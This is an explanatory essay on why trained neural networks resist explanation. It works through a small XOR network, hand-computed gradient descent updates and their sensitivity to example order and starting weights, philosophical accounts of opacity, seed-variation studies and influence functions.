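# Why trained neural networks are hard to explain: automatic reweighting and complexity

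## What has to be explained in a trained model?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, connected parts. It takes in numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or a loan applicant's age and income) and produces numbers that people read as a classification or a prediction. The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part's value counts in the next part's sum. Large networks have billions of weights. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and a learning algorithm, but they don't choose the values of the weights. The algorithm adjusts those a little at a time until the outputs come close to the right answers, and the network with its final weights is called a trained model.

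Trained neural networks are often accurate but usually hard to explain. The engineers who built one can print out every number in it and still have no good explanation for why it turned down a particular applicant. Computer scientists and philosophers call such models opaque, or black boxes, and a research field called explainable AI works on ways to make them understandable. Philosophers tend to first ask what exactly is missing from our understanding, and which features of a neural network are responsible. Two features come up often: training sets the weights without any person choosing them, and a prediction involves more interacting calculations than a person can follow.

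### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers of science divide an explanation into two parts, with Latin names that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used in a well-known 1948 paper. The explanandum (plural explananda) is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans (plural explanantia) is what someone offers to explain it. For example, a staircase might have one lamp and two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top. The explanandum is that the lamp is on. A decent explanans is that the lower switch is up, the upper switch is down, and the lamp is on whenever exactly one switch is up.

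In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) apply the pair of terms to machine learning. They treat an explanation as the answer to a why-question, in this case why a model predicted a particular output for a particular input.

We can also ask why either switch can turn the lamp off. The answer is that an electrician wired it that way so that people wouldn't have to climb the stairs in the dark. That is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why the lamp is on tonight. It is easy to replace one question with another halfway through an argument about neural networks. A network that computes whether the lamp is on from the positions of the two switches is small enough for us to keep the questions separate.

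### A network with nine numbers

Call the two inputs x₁ and x₂, and let each be 0 or 1. The network should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Here is a network that computes it:

y = w·max(Wx + b, 0) + c

W is a two-by-two grid of weights, all equal to 1. The other values are b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0, which makes nine numbers in all.

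The parts have standard names. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a neuron, or unit, as a function that takes the weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through an activation function. The constant is the unit's bias. The activation function here is max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0; engineers call it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Written out unit by unit, the network is:

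h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The units h₁ and h₂ form a layer, and y forms another. The online textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network of this type as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each function is a layer and takes the values of the layer before it. The last is the output layer and the ones before it are hidden layers. "Hidden" means only that their values are neither the input nor the final answer. Anyone can look at them, and for four inputs it takes a minute to work them all out:

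| Input (x₁, x₂) | Wx | Wx + b | Hidden values (h₁, h₂) | Output y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The first hidden unit's value is the number of inputs that are 1. The second unit's value is 0 unless both inputs are 1. The output is the first unit's value, minus 2 when both inputs are 1.

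The hidden layer and the activation function are both necessary. If the output were a plain weighted sum, y = a·x₁ + d·x₂ + e, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would add up to a + d + 2e, and so would the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR needs the first pair to add up to 0 and the second to 2, so no choice of a, d and e works. Adding a hidden layer without an activation function doesn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a recap of a textbook chapter, explains that the two inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no single straight line can separate them from the other two. *Breaking Through*, a chapter on multi-layer networks, describes the solution as a change of coordinates. In the table, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden values, (1, 0), and a straight line can separate that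 point from the other inputs' hidden values, (0, 0) and (2, 1).

Even in a network this small, you can't tell how important an input is from its weights alone. Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, a paper on responsibility for machine errors, explain weights with the example of a criminal risk assessment, where a high weight on age means that age is important to the classification. This holds for a model that just adds up its inputs. In the XOR network, however, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1, while all the weights on x₁ stay the same. The input x₁ therefore has no importance of its own in this network, only an effect that depends on x₂, and finding that effect requires working through the rest of the calculation.

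### Four questions about the same network

The nine numbers in the network above have the values they do because a person wanted a counting unit and a correcting unit and chose weights to suit. If a learning algorithm had produced the same nine numbers, the explanation would instead have to include the values the weights started from, the training data, and the long series of small changes made during training. Gradient descent usually makes these changes, shifting each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

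It wouldn't be enough to reply that the network had to compute XOR. Other weights compute it as well. Here is a second network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

y = h₁ + h₂

It gives the same four answers by taking the difference between the inputs instead of counting them. So the task does not explain why training ended at one set of weights and not the other.

A person can understand a training procedure without understanding what happens when a computer follows it, just as someone can know all the rules of chess and have no idea why a particular game ended in a draw. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, holds that the training procedure is transparent and only the trained model is opaque, since students in a first course often write the procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl hold that learning is opaque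 even to the designers of a network, who have full access to it. Both can be right, because the paper is describing the instructions and Stein and Raidl are describing their execution. The course of a training run and the weights it ends with are the parts that are hard to explain.

A different question is what rule the trained model follows, which can be answered without mentioning training. For the first XOR network, "count the ones and cancel a count of two" is a fair answer. "Exactly one input is 1" is a weaker answer because it fits both networks, even though they compute different functions. When both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Checking only the four original inputs would not reveal this difference. For a model whose inputs are photographs, nobody can check more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a list of right answers leaves much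 about the rule unknown.

We may also need to explain why a particular input gave a particular output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. In the example, (1, 1) gave 0 because h₁ was 2, h₂ was 1, and 2 − 2·1 = 0. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues think that good explanations are contrastive, meaning that they show why the model gave this answer and not some other one. On that view, the explanation can leave out most of the arithmetic. The output was 0 and not 1 because the second input was also 1, which brought h₂ above zero.

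In *Axe the X in XAI*, a critique of how explainable AI uses the word "explanation", Páez distinguishes between these last two explananda, the whole model and the single prediction. Tools for single predictions usually look for the input features that made a difference. Tools for the whole model usually build a second, simpler model whose outputs approximate those of the original. This is one kind of post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a finished model that comes from a separate method. Páez adds that most philosophical theories of explanation deal with particular facts or events. A model that maps endlessly many inputs to outputs is more like a law of nature in its generality, and philosophers don't agree on how to explain a law. A theory that handles the applicant's question may therefore not help a regulator who asks about the whole model.

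The remaining question is whether anyone can learn something about the world from the model. Suppose the inputs record the positions of the two switches on the staircase and the output is a prediction about the lamp. The network is right every time, but it carries no information about the wires in the wall. It would be just as accurate if a small computer ran the lamp by radio, with no wires between the switches. Anyone who has read the table understands the model completely, but still does not know how the switches control the lamp.

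Scientists face this with much larger models. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which protein scientists had struggled to do for decades. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, point out that its success leaves unexplained both how proteins fold and how AlphaFold2 itself works. Researchers disagree about whether the second gap causes the first. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity or black-box nature is not what limits how much people can understand with its help. The staircase is a reason to keep the two gaps separate, but some definitions combine them. Stein and Raidl, for instance, use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a model's function encodes, which covers both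 the rule and its relation to the world.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

The most widely used definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time exactly when at least one of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" is unknown to the agent at that time. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know all of these elements.

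So a model is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, and calling it simply "opaque" leaves out both parts of that definition. For example, the XOR network is opaque to someone who has seen only its formula and doesn't know what max means. After ten minutes with a table, it is no longer opaque to that person, even though the network hasn't changed.

The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step to accept the theorem and another finds it too trivial to count. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) proposes that an element is relevant to an agent if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. His main case is a system that estimates the risk of a loan. The bank teller who types in the data has to know what sort of entry goes under income and which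 output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system has to know about the variables in between. Zednik argues that the weights aren't relevant to many other people, because they can't cite a weight to explain anything to themselves. Even for engineers, the weights may not be the most useful elements to know, because trained networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that don't correspond to individual weights.

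Opacity is also relative to time, which the word "impossible" can hide. Humphreys considers simulations essentially opaque because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He accepts that new mathematics could remove this limit. If someone found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the step from model to application would no longer be opaque. Zednik also takes "impossible" in the definition to depend on an agent's time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce what is impossible. A claim that experts cannot explain a model is therefore partly about the tools available when the claim was made, and it may stop being true as tools improve.

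People can also lack knowledge of a model for reasons that have little to do with neural networks. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings of its system to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, where the workings are available but most people lack the skills to read them. The third comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. According to Berber and Srećković's summary, Burrell describes this third form as a mismatch between the mathematical procedures of machine learning and the way humans interpret meaning.

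Secrecy and illiteracy do real harm, and the rejected applicant may not care which of the three is to blame. But a court order can end the secrecy, and a few courses in mathematics and programming can end the illiteracy for the person who takes them. The mismatch would still remain, so it is the only one of the three that concerns neural networks themselves. The best evidence that something remains unexplained comes from the developers. They have the code, the data, the technical training and all the weights, yet Zednik notes that they are often the first to ask for further explanations, sometimes just to find out why a system performs badly. Berber and Srećković would allow that a model is a grey box to its developers, who know the general principles on which it works. They use "opaque" for the part that even experts don't understand.

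### The claim

On the account discussed here, automatic reweighting and complexity are the two sources of what even experts cannot explain in a trained model. In automatic reweighting, a learning algorithm changes a model's weights in response to data, without a person choosing the values. Statisticians also use "reweighting" to mean giving some training examples more importance than others, but here the weights are those inside the model, like the entries of W and w. Complexity is the number of a model's units, connections and operations and the way they interact. The term is used informally and does not refer to a formal measure such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

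The idea that these are separate sources is older than current models. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, held that computations become opaque either because they run too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs. Berber and Srećković make a similar division for machine learning. They argue that nobody has access to an explicit statement of what a model has learned, because the model adjusts its own weights, and that the model is in any case too complex for anyone to comprehend the route from input to output.

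The claim is that the process by which a trained neural network arrives at its predictions is an explanandum that lacks an explanans because of automatic reweighting and complexity. Boge and colleagues summarise a version by Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović, who hold that opacity and machine learning's indifference to theory together block access to explanations of both how the model reaches its predictions and the phenomenon it predicts. The claim is stronger than saying that explanations of neural networks are long or that few people can follow them. It is also ambiguous, because "process" can mean the training that produced the weights or the calculation that takes an input to an output, and an explanans might be found for one but not the other.

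## How does automatic reweighting make training hard to explain?

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. On a network as small as the XOR example, one step is simple enough to do with a pencil. But after one or two steps, it is already hard to say why a weight has the value it has.

### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the network is, which engineers call the loss. If the network outputs y for a training example and the right answer (the target) is t, a common choice is half the squared error:

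L = ½(y − t)²

The loss is 0 when the output is right, and doubling the error makes the loss four times as large. The ½ is a convenience that makes the slope of the loss with respect to the output exactly y − t. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* uses this loss for a small network like the XOR one and derives it from the assumption that errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

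Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. For each parameter we can ask how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. The answer is the slope for that parameter, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. The XOR network has nine parameters, so its gradient has nine entries. A positive slope means that lowering the parameter lowers the loss, and a negative slope means that raising it does. The rule for changing a parameter is then:

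new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that an engineer chooses beforehand. All the parameters change at once, using slopes calculated from their old values. Because a slope is only accurate for very small changes, a large learning rate can overshoot.

The computer finds the slopes by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule from calculus. For an early weight, it multiplies the effects at each stage between that weight and the output.

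### One update by hand

If the first XOR network from the previous section has output weights w = (1, −1) instead of (1, −2), it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four inputs. The only mistake is on (1, 1), where the hidden values are 2 and 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the target is 0. The loss on that example is 0.5.

Since y − t is 1, each slope of the loss is the same as the slope of the output. Raising w₁ raises the output at a rate of 2, because h₁ is 2. Raising w₂ does so at a rate of 1, because h₂ is 1. The first hidden unit feeds into the output with a weight of 1, so its incoming weights and its bias all have a slope of 1. The second feeds in with a weight of −1, so its slopes are −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update looks like this:

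| Parameter | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| w₂ | −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Each weight into h₁ (first row of W) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each weight into h₂ (second row of W) | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Bias of h₁ | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Bias of h₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |

The hidden values for (1, 1) are now 1.7 and 1.3, and the output is 0.8 × 1.7 − 1.1 × 1.3 − 0.1 = −0.17, which is much closer to 0 than before. But the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were correct at 1, have both fallen to 0.32. The total loss over all four inputs has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.48, with two medium errors and two small ones replacing one large one.

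A person repairing this network would have changed only w₂, setting it to −2. The algorithm changed all nine parameters because each had some effect on the wrong output. A slope measures the size of that effect, not whether the parameter was at fault. Only someone who knows the plan, in which one unit counts and another corrects, can identify w₂ as the faulty parameter.

We can't even divide the improvement exactly among the changes that produced it. If only the two output weights had changed, the output for (1, 1) would have dropped by 0.5. The change to c alone would have lowered it by 0.1, and the changes to the hidden layer alone by 0.6. These add up to 1.2, but the actual drop was 1.17, because the output weights multiply hidden values that were changing at the same time. The discrepancy is small after one step on nine parameters, but a real training run has many steps, and each starts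 from the results of the previous one.

### The order of the examples

Suppose the algorithm also sees the example (1, 0), with target 1. If this example comes first, the output is already correct, every slope is 0 and nothing changes. The example (1, 1) then produces the update in the table above. If (1, 1) comes first, however, the network outputs 0.32 when (1, 0) arrives. The error is now −0.68, and the algorithm makes a second round of changes. The two orders end in different networks:

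| | (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 1), then (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| w | (0.8, −1.1) | (0.854, −1.086) |
| c | −0.1 | −0.032 |
| Weights into h₁ | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.954 and 0.9 |
| Weights into h₂ | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.025 and 1.1 |
| b | (−0.1, −0.9) | (−0.046, −0.975) |
| Output for (0, 0) | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| Output for (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Output for (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Output for (1, 1) | −0.17 | 0.26 |

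Both cases used the same starting values, examples, learning rate and rule. In the right-hand column, the network even gives different outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), although XOR gives the same output for both. The only cause is that the data included (1, 0) but not (0, 1).

An engineer could remove the order effect by averaging the slopes over all the examples before changing any weights. With millions of examples, each step would take a lot of computing, so the algorithm usually works through small random batches, whose order matters.

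In the right-hand column, w₁ is 0.854 because it started at 1, the first example subtracted 0.2, and the second added 0.054. That 0.054 is the learning rate of 0.1 times the error of 0.68 times the hidden value of 0.8, and the error depended on seven of the nine parameters as the first example had left them. This account is complete and correct, but it doesn't tell us what w₁ is for. In the hand-built network, w₂ was −2 because the output had to drop by 2 when both inputs were 1, and anyone who knew the plan could have worked that out without knowing the history of the other values. In the trained network, each weight has a history that depends on the histories of other weights. The closest thing we have to a reason is that changing all nine values together in this way lowered the loss on the example at hand.

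Boge and Grünke note that training may take tens of thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data. To trace exactly how a network reached its final weights, someone would have to review every step.

### A calculator and a model that learns

In *The Automated Laplacean Demon*, Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2021) compare machine learning models to a pocket calculator to support their version of the claim about the missing explanans. Most people don't know how a calculator works and couldn't do its harder sums in their heads, but every step from a particular input to its output is known, and someone could spell it out. They argue that this path is not available for a machine learning model, because the model's internal logic changes as it learns from data. They see this as the difference between machine learning and other tools.

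The comparison is accurate about where the logic comes from. A calculator has a circuit for carrying a digit because a designer knew that addition needs one, and the circuit stays the same no matter how many sums it does. In the trained XOR network, nobody chose the second hidden unit's bias of −0.975.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about the steps themselves. When training stops, the weights stop changing, and the network's logic is then as fixed as the calculator's. Anyone can write out the calculation for (1, 0) in the right-hand column line by line. Past changes to the logic therefore don't hide the finished model's steps, although they do mean there is no designer's reason for each one. If the steps of a large model are also unavailable, the cause must be the model's complexity, meaning the number of steps and the way they interact, rather than its training.

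Boge and Grünke make a similar distinction by comparing neural networks with the computer simulations at ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A full ATLAS simulation can involve around a million lines of code, more than anyone can review, but physicists based each part on a model from physics and repeatedly intervene to tune it. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters automatically, without a researcher directing the individual steps. Boge and Grünke call the resulting opacity "induced by the method" and say that complexity is only part of the cause. The XOR example supports them, since a network with nine parameters is about as simple as a network can be, and after training there is still no individual reason for each weight's value.

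Boge and Grünke, however, classify this opacity as contingent, meaning that it depends on the observer. Their reason is that Laplace's demon, an intelligence the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined could calculate the whole future from the present, could compute every step of a training run from the data and the starting values. They also remark that carrying out all the steps wouldn't automatically give the demon insight, though it would provide an excellent basis for it. Similarly, the arithmetic is easy to follow when doing the update by hand, but 0.854 still looks arbitrary.

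### Training as a dynamical system

Stein and Raidl give the most detailed argument that the learning process is hard to understand. They cite Anders Søgaard, who defines training opacity as experts' inability to say, on inspection, how the training data led to the model's parameters. Their own term, learning opacity, is broader and also covers larger patterns in how the weights change over time. For example, engineers can see that some runs settle quickly and others never do, or that a network sometimes starts doing well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples (which researchers call grokking), without knowing why.

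Stein and Raidl propose treating training as a dynamical system, a kind of mathematical model that scientists use for the weather or animal populations. Such a model has a state, a set of all possible states, and a rule for getting from one state to the next. In training, the state is the list of current weight values, the rule is the weight update, and the training data are the environment. Stein and Raidl then argue that training is a complex system in the natural scientists' sense, meaning that many parts interact and an ordered result emerges without central control. "Complexity" here refers to how the process behaves over time, not to the structure of the finished model.

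Stein and Raidl base their argument on three properties of complex systems. For each property, they ask how it limits understanding in the natural sciences and whether it does the same in machine learning. They usually find that it causes a different problem in machine learning.

### Sensitivity to the starting weights

In some systems, a small change at the start leads to a very different outcome. A ball on the ridge of a roof rolls left or right depending on a tiny displacement. Stein and Raidl also use the logistic map, a formula that biologists apply to population sizes: xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ). With r = 4, the tenth value is about 0.530 if the starting value is 0.51, and about 0.996 if it is 0.52.

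The XOR network can show the same thing. If the faulty starting network, with w = (1, −1), has a bias of −1.99 instead of −1 on its second hidden unit, that unit's value for the input (1, 1) is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01. One update on this example raises it to about 0.61, and the unit is then an active part of the network. If the bias instead starts 0.02 lower, at −2.01, the sum is −0.01 for this input and lower still for the other three, so the activation function always turns it into 0. Small changes to the unit's bias or weights then have no effect on the output, so their slopes are all 0 and training never changes them. With only one working hidden unit, the network can never learn XOR, because such a unit's output can only rise, or only fall, as its weighted sum grows, and XOR requires both.

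A unit is saturated when its activation function is nearly flat at the unit's current input, so that its weights hardly change. Networks normally start from random weights, drawn from a probability distribution that the engineer chooses. One of the older results that Stein and Raidl rely on is Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio's 2010 report that, for certain activation functions, this choice strongly influences how many units are saturated at the start and during training. With the hyperbolic tangent, the choice made a difference of up to 12% in test error, the error on examples not used in training. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues described an image classification task in which a network converged with one distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter.

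In the natural sciences, this kind of sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether a model is right. Nobody can measure the state of the atmosphere exactly, so a bad forecast may come from a bad model or from a small measurement error. More precise measurements may not bring the forecast closer to the actual weather. Scientists then have to rely on repeated observation and statistics.

Stein and Raidl accept that machine learning doesn't have this problem. A researcher who has the learning algorithm, the settings, the data and the source code has a complete and accurate representation of the process. They think machine learning instead weakens pragmatic understanding, a term they take from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. Someone has pragmatic understanding if they can foresee the characteristic consequences of a set-up without doing the exact calculation, and can use that foresight to control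 the result. The effects of a method for choosing the starting weights are usually very hard to foresee, and Stein and Raidl say that finding the right method is often guesswork.

### Feedback between each weight and the whole

In a system with feedback, the parts and the whole affect each other. Stein and Raidl's example is a population of predators and their prey. Each successful hunt reduces the number of prey, and the number of prey determines how easy the next hunt will be.

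Training has the same structure, because the slope for one weight depends on the current values of other weights throughout the network. When the algorithm changes that weight, it changes the slopes for the others, which then affect how the first weight changes next. The XOR example contained one turn of this loop, when the changes for (1, 1) produced the error that the algorithm then corrected on (1, 0).

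In natural systems, feedback often means that no formula gives the state of every part at a later time, so researchers use computer simulations, which can themselves be opaque. Machine learning researchers can observe training directly, so they don't need to simulate it. But they lack a usable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback might be one reason. Researchers therefore have to run experiments and generalise from the results.

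That introduces the ordinary weaknesses of experimental science. Stein and Raidl draw on a 2024 paper by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, who complain that machine learning experiments often favour the result researchers hope to show and focus on how well models perform. Important concepts lack clear definitions, so it isn't obvious how to test for them. Researchers also use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold in practice, then overstate how reliable the results are. Some findings could not be reproduced. These problems make training harder to understand, but better research habits could remove some of them without changing how networks learn.

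### Sensitivity to the training data

Stein and Raidl's last property is context sensitivity, meaning that conditions outside the system influence its behaviour. Some species of ant forage all day in mild weather but take a break at midday when it is hot. The order of conditions can matter too. If a plant gets a lot of sun before it is watered, it may already have dried out.

For a network, the outside conditions are the training data. The data are supposed to influence the result, so that the network can learn different things from different data. Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who altered how well the labels in an image data set matched the images. This changed both how fast the network trained and how well it performed on new images.

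The evidence on the order of examples comes from curriculum learning, in which engineers control which examples a network sees at each stage, often putting easy ones first. In a 2009 experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the harder set had more varied shapes. Performance on new pictures depended on whether the network saw the easy set first and on when it switched to the harder one. In 2019, Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall found, using the small batches common in practice, that the choice of curriculum also affects how fast training converges. So order matters in larger networks as well as in the XOR example.

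Context sensitivity makes explanations in the natural sciences less general. A rule that holds for ants in mild weather may fail in the heat, so biologists need more rules, each covering fewer cases. Stein and Raidl leave open whether the same happens with explanations of training. Researchers often test whether a model's performance holds up when the data changes, but they know of no study that tests whether an explanation of training does.

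They are more confident that pragmatic understanding suffers. Their example is a 2017 result by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who made a change to a single training image that was invisible to the eye. Training with the altered image reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the picture. The change was adversarial, meaning it was designed to do damage, so the result shows how sensitive training can be but is little evidence of how much an ordinary slight change in the data would matter.

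### How far the argument reaches

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning may be irreducible. All three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing or weakening them would make training a different process. They suspect that attempts to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless people build interpretable algorithms from the start.

Stein and Raidl's evidence on starting weights is weaker than their comparison with the weather suggests. In the natural sciences, sensitivity to initial conditions means that two nearly identical states develop differently. Glorot and Bengio, like He and colleagues, compared strategies for drawing the weights, and a new strategy can change every starting weight at once. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the strategy matters more than the precise values, and that it is debatable whether a different distribution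 counts as a small change. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did find sensitivity of the more usual kind. Changing a single starting weight made otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity faded early in training.

If the strategy for choosing starting weights matters more than their exact values, training is somewhat easier to understand, because we can predict something about how it will go from a fairly simple fact, such as how widely the starting weights are spread. Saturation, for example, explains slow or failed training without following any individual weight, and engineers can act on that explanation. Many now use a rule from the 2015 paper by He and colleagues that sets the spread of a unit's starting weights according to how many inputs the unit has. Choosing starting weights may still involve guesswork, but less than if only the exact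 values mattered.

Feedback alone doesn't make training hard to understand either. When we fit a straight line to some points by gradient descent, there is feedback because the best change to the line's steepness depends on its current height, and the best change to its height depends on its steepness. Yet with a small enough learning rate, and all the points used at every step, training reaches the same best line from any starting line, and a textbook formula gives that line in advance. A neural network has no such formula, because its layers multiply weights by one another and its activation functions switch units on and off. Training can therefore end in many different places, as it did for the two XOR networks in the previous section. Whether learning in small steps alone makes a model opaque is a separate dispute.

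The admission that researchers have a complete representation of training matters most for the claim that training lacks an explanans. With the code, the data, the starting values and the order of the examples, a computer can produce the full history of every weight. People still lack a short account that would let them foresee the result or see why it makes sense, but they aren't missing an unrecorded or hidden fact about the process. Stein and Raidl say that learning opacity isn't a matter of cognitive limitation, but this fits badly with their use of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a scientist can foresee without calculating. An experienced engineer foresees more than a beginner, and both would foresee more with a better theory.

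For the same reason, "irreducible" may be too strong. People can come to understand a process better even if it remains sensitive. We understand why the ball on the roof is unpredictable, and scientists can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following each animal. Stein and Raidl mention a similar approach for machine learning, which is to find a coarser level of description than individual weights. A theory at that level might explain why a training run converged or why one curriculum worked better than another. It probably wouldn't explain why a particular weight ended at 0.854, but that explanation isn't needed for many purposes.

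## How much of a training run can be reconstructed afterwards?

A full log of the weights in a training run records what happened, but it explains a weight only if it supports a claim about what would have happened if the training had been different. In the XOR network, w₁ went from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.854. The example (1, 0) explains the last step because w₁ would have stayed at 0.8 without it.

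Anyone can check that claim by retraining without (1, 0). But retraining a large language model for every example is too expensive, so researchers use smaller models or try to predict the result of retraining.

### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. In training, it determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can therefore compare runs that differ only in their seeds to see which results depend on these random choices.

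In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared fifty training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. All fifty runs used the same code, settings and collection of English documents, and each lasted 143,000 updates.

For models of the same size, the seed usually made little difference to overall performance. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds and rose at about the same points in training. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the models' hidden values. At each stage of training, these classifiers did about equally well across seeds.

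The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at around 0.5 after about 10,000 updates. If the questions had four options, all chosen equally often, two models would give the same answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So two runs can reach the same score while getting different questions right. Someone who wants to know why a model got a particular question wrong may find that another seed would have got it right.

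In two of the ten largest models, the loss suddenly spiked during training and accuracy dropped. To see when the problem began, the researchers described each saved model by statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then used a statistical model to sort the saved models into five states. The two bad runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. They also didn't test whether changing a run's state would rescue it, so the early departure may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

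Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the way the documents were divided into batches, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. We also can't tell whether the models reached similar scores by similar calculations. Comparing their weights one by one wouldn't settle this, because two lists of weights can look completely different even when the networks compute the same function. For example, if we swapped the two hidden units in the XOR network, together with all their weights, its function wouldn't change. To find out whether two runs learned the same thing, we have to work out what their weights compute.

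### Estimating the effect of one example

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for a prediction. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining: training again without one example, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million extra training runs. Influence functions estimate all of these changes from a single run.

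To calculate it, we give every training example an importance and multiply the example's loss by that number during training. Normal training gives every example an importance of 1, and an importance of 0 removes the example. We then choose a result to explain, such as the trained network's output for a certain input, and find the result's slope with respect to one example's importance. Since removing the example lowers its importance by 1, the estimated effect of removal is minus the slope. For a group of examples, we add up the estimates.

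The update from the previous section is small enough to do this by hand. The network started with output weights w = (1, −1), and one update on the example (1, 1) lowered its output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0.32. If (1, 1) has importance v, the output for (1, 0) after the update is:

y = 1 − 0.7v + 0.02v²

At v = 1, the output is 0.32 and its slope is −0.7 + 0.04 = −0.66. The influence function therefore predicts that removing (1, 1) would raise the output by 0.66. Without the example there is no update and the output stays at 1, so the true rise is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

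The estimate is worse for the loss than for the output. The loss for (1, 0) after the update is about 0.23, and removing (1, 1) would bring it to 0. But the slope predicts a fall of about 0.45, which would make the loss negative, and that is impossible for a squared error. An influence function extrapolates in a straight line, so it works best for small changes. Removing one example from a million is usually a small change, but removing the only example, as we did here, is a large one.

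An example can also matter in one run and not in another. If the network had started with output weights (1, −2), it would already have given the right output for (1, 1). The example would have caused no update, so removing it would have changed nothing.

### Influence that changes with the seed

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) found that influence varied in the same way in larger networks trained on handwritten characters. One set of networks distinguished the digits 0 and 1, and another the letters A and B. Each task had about a thousand training images. For every test image, the researchers ranked the training images by influence, then compared the rankings from networks that differed only in their starting weights.

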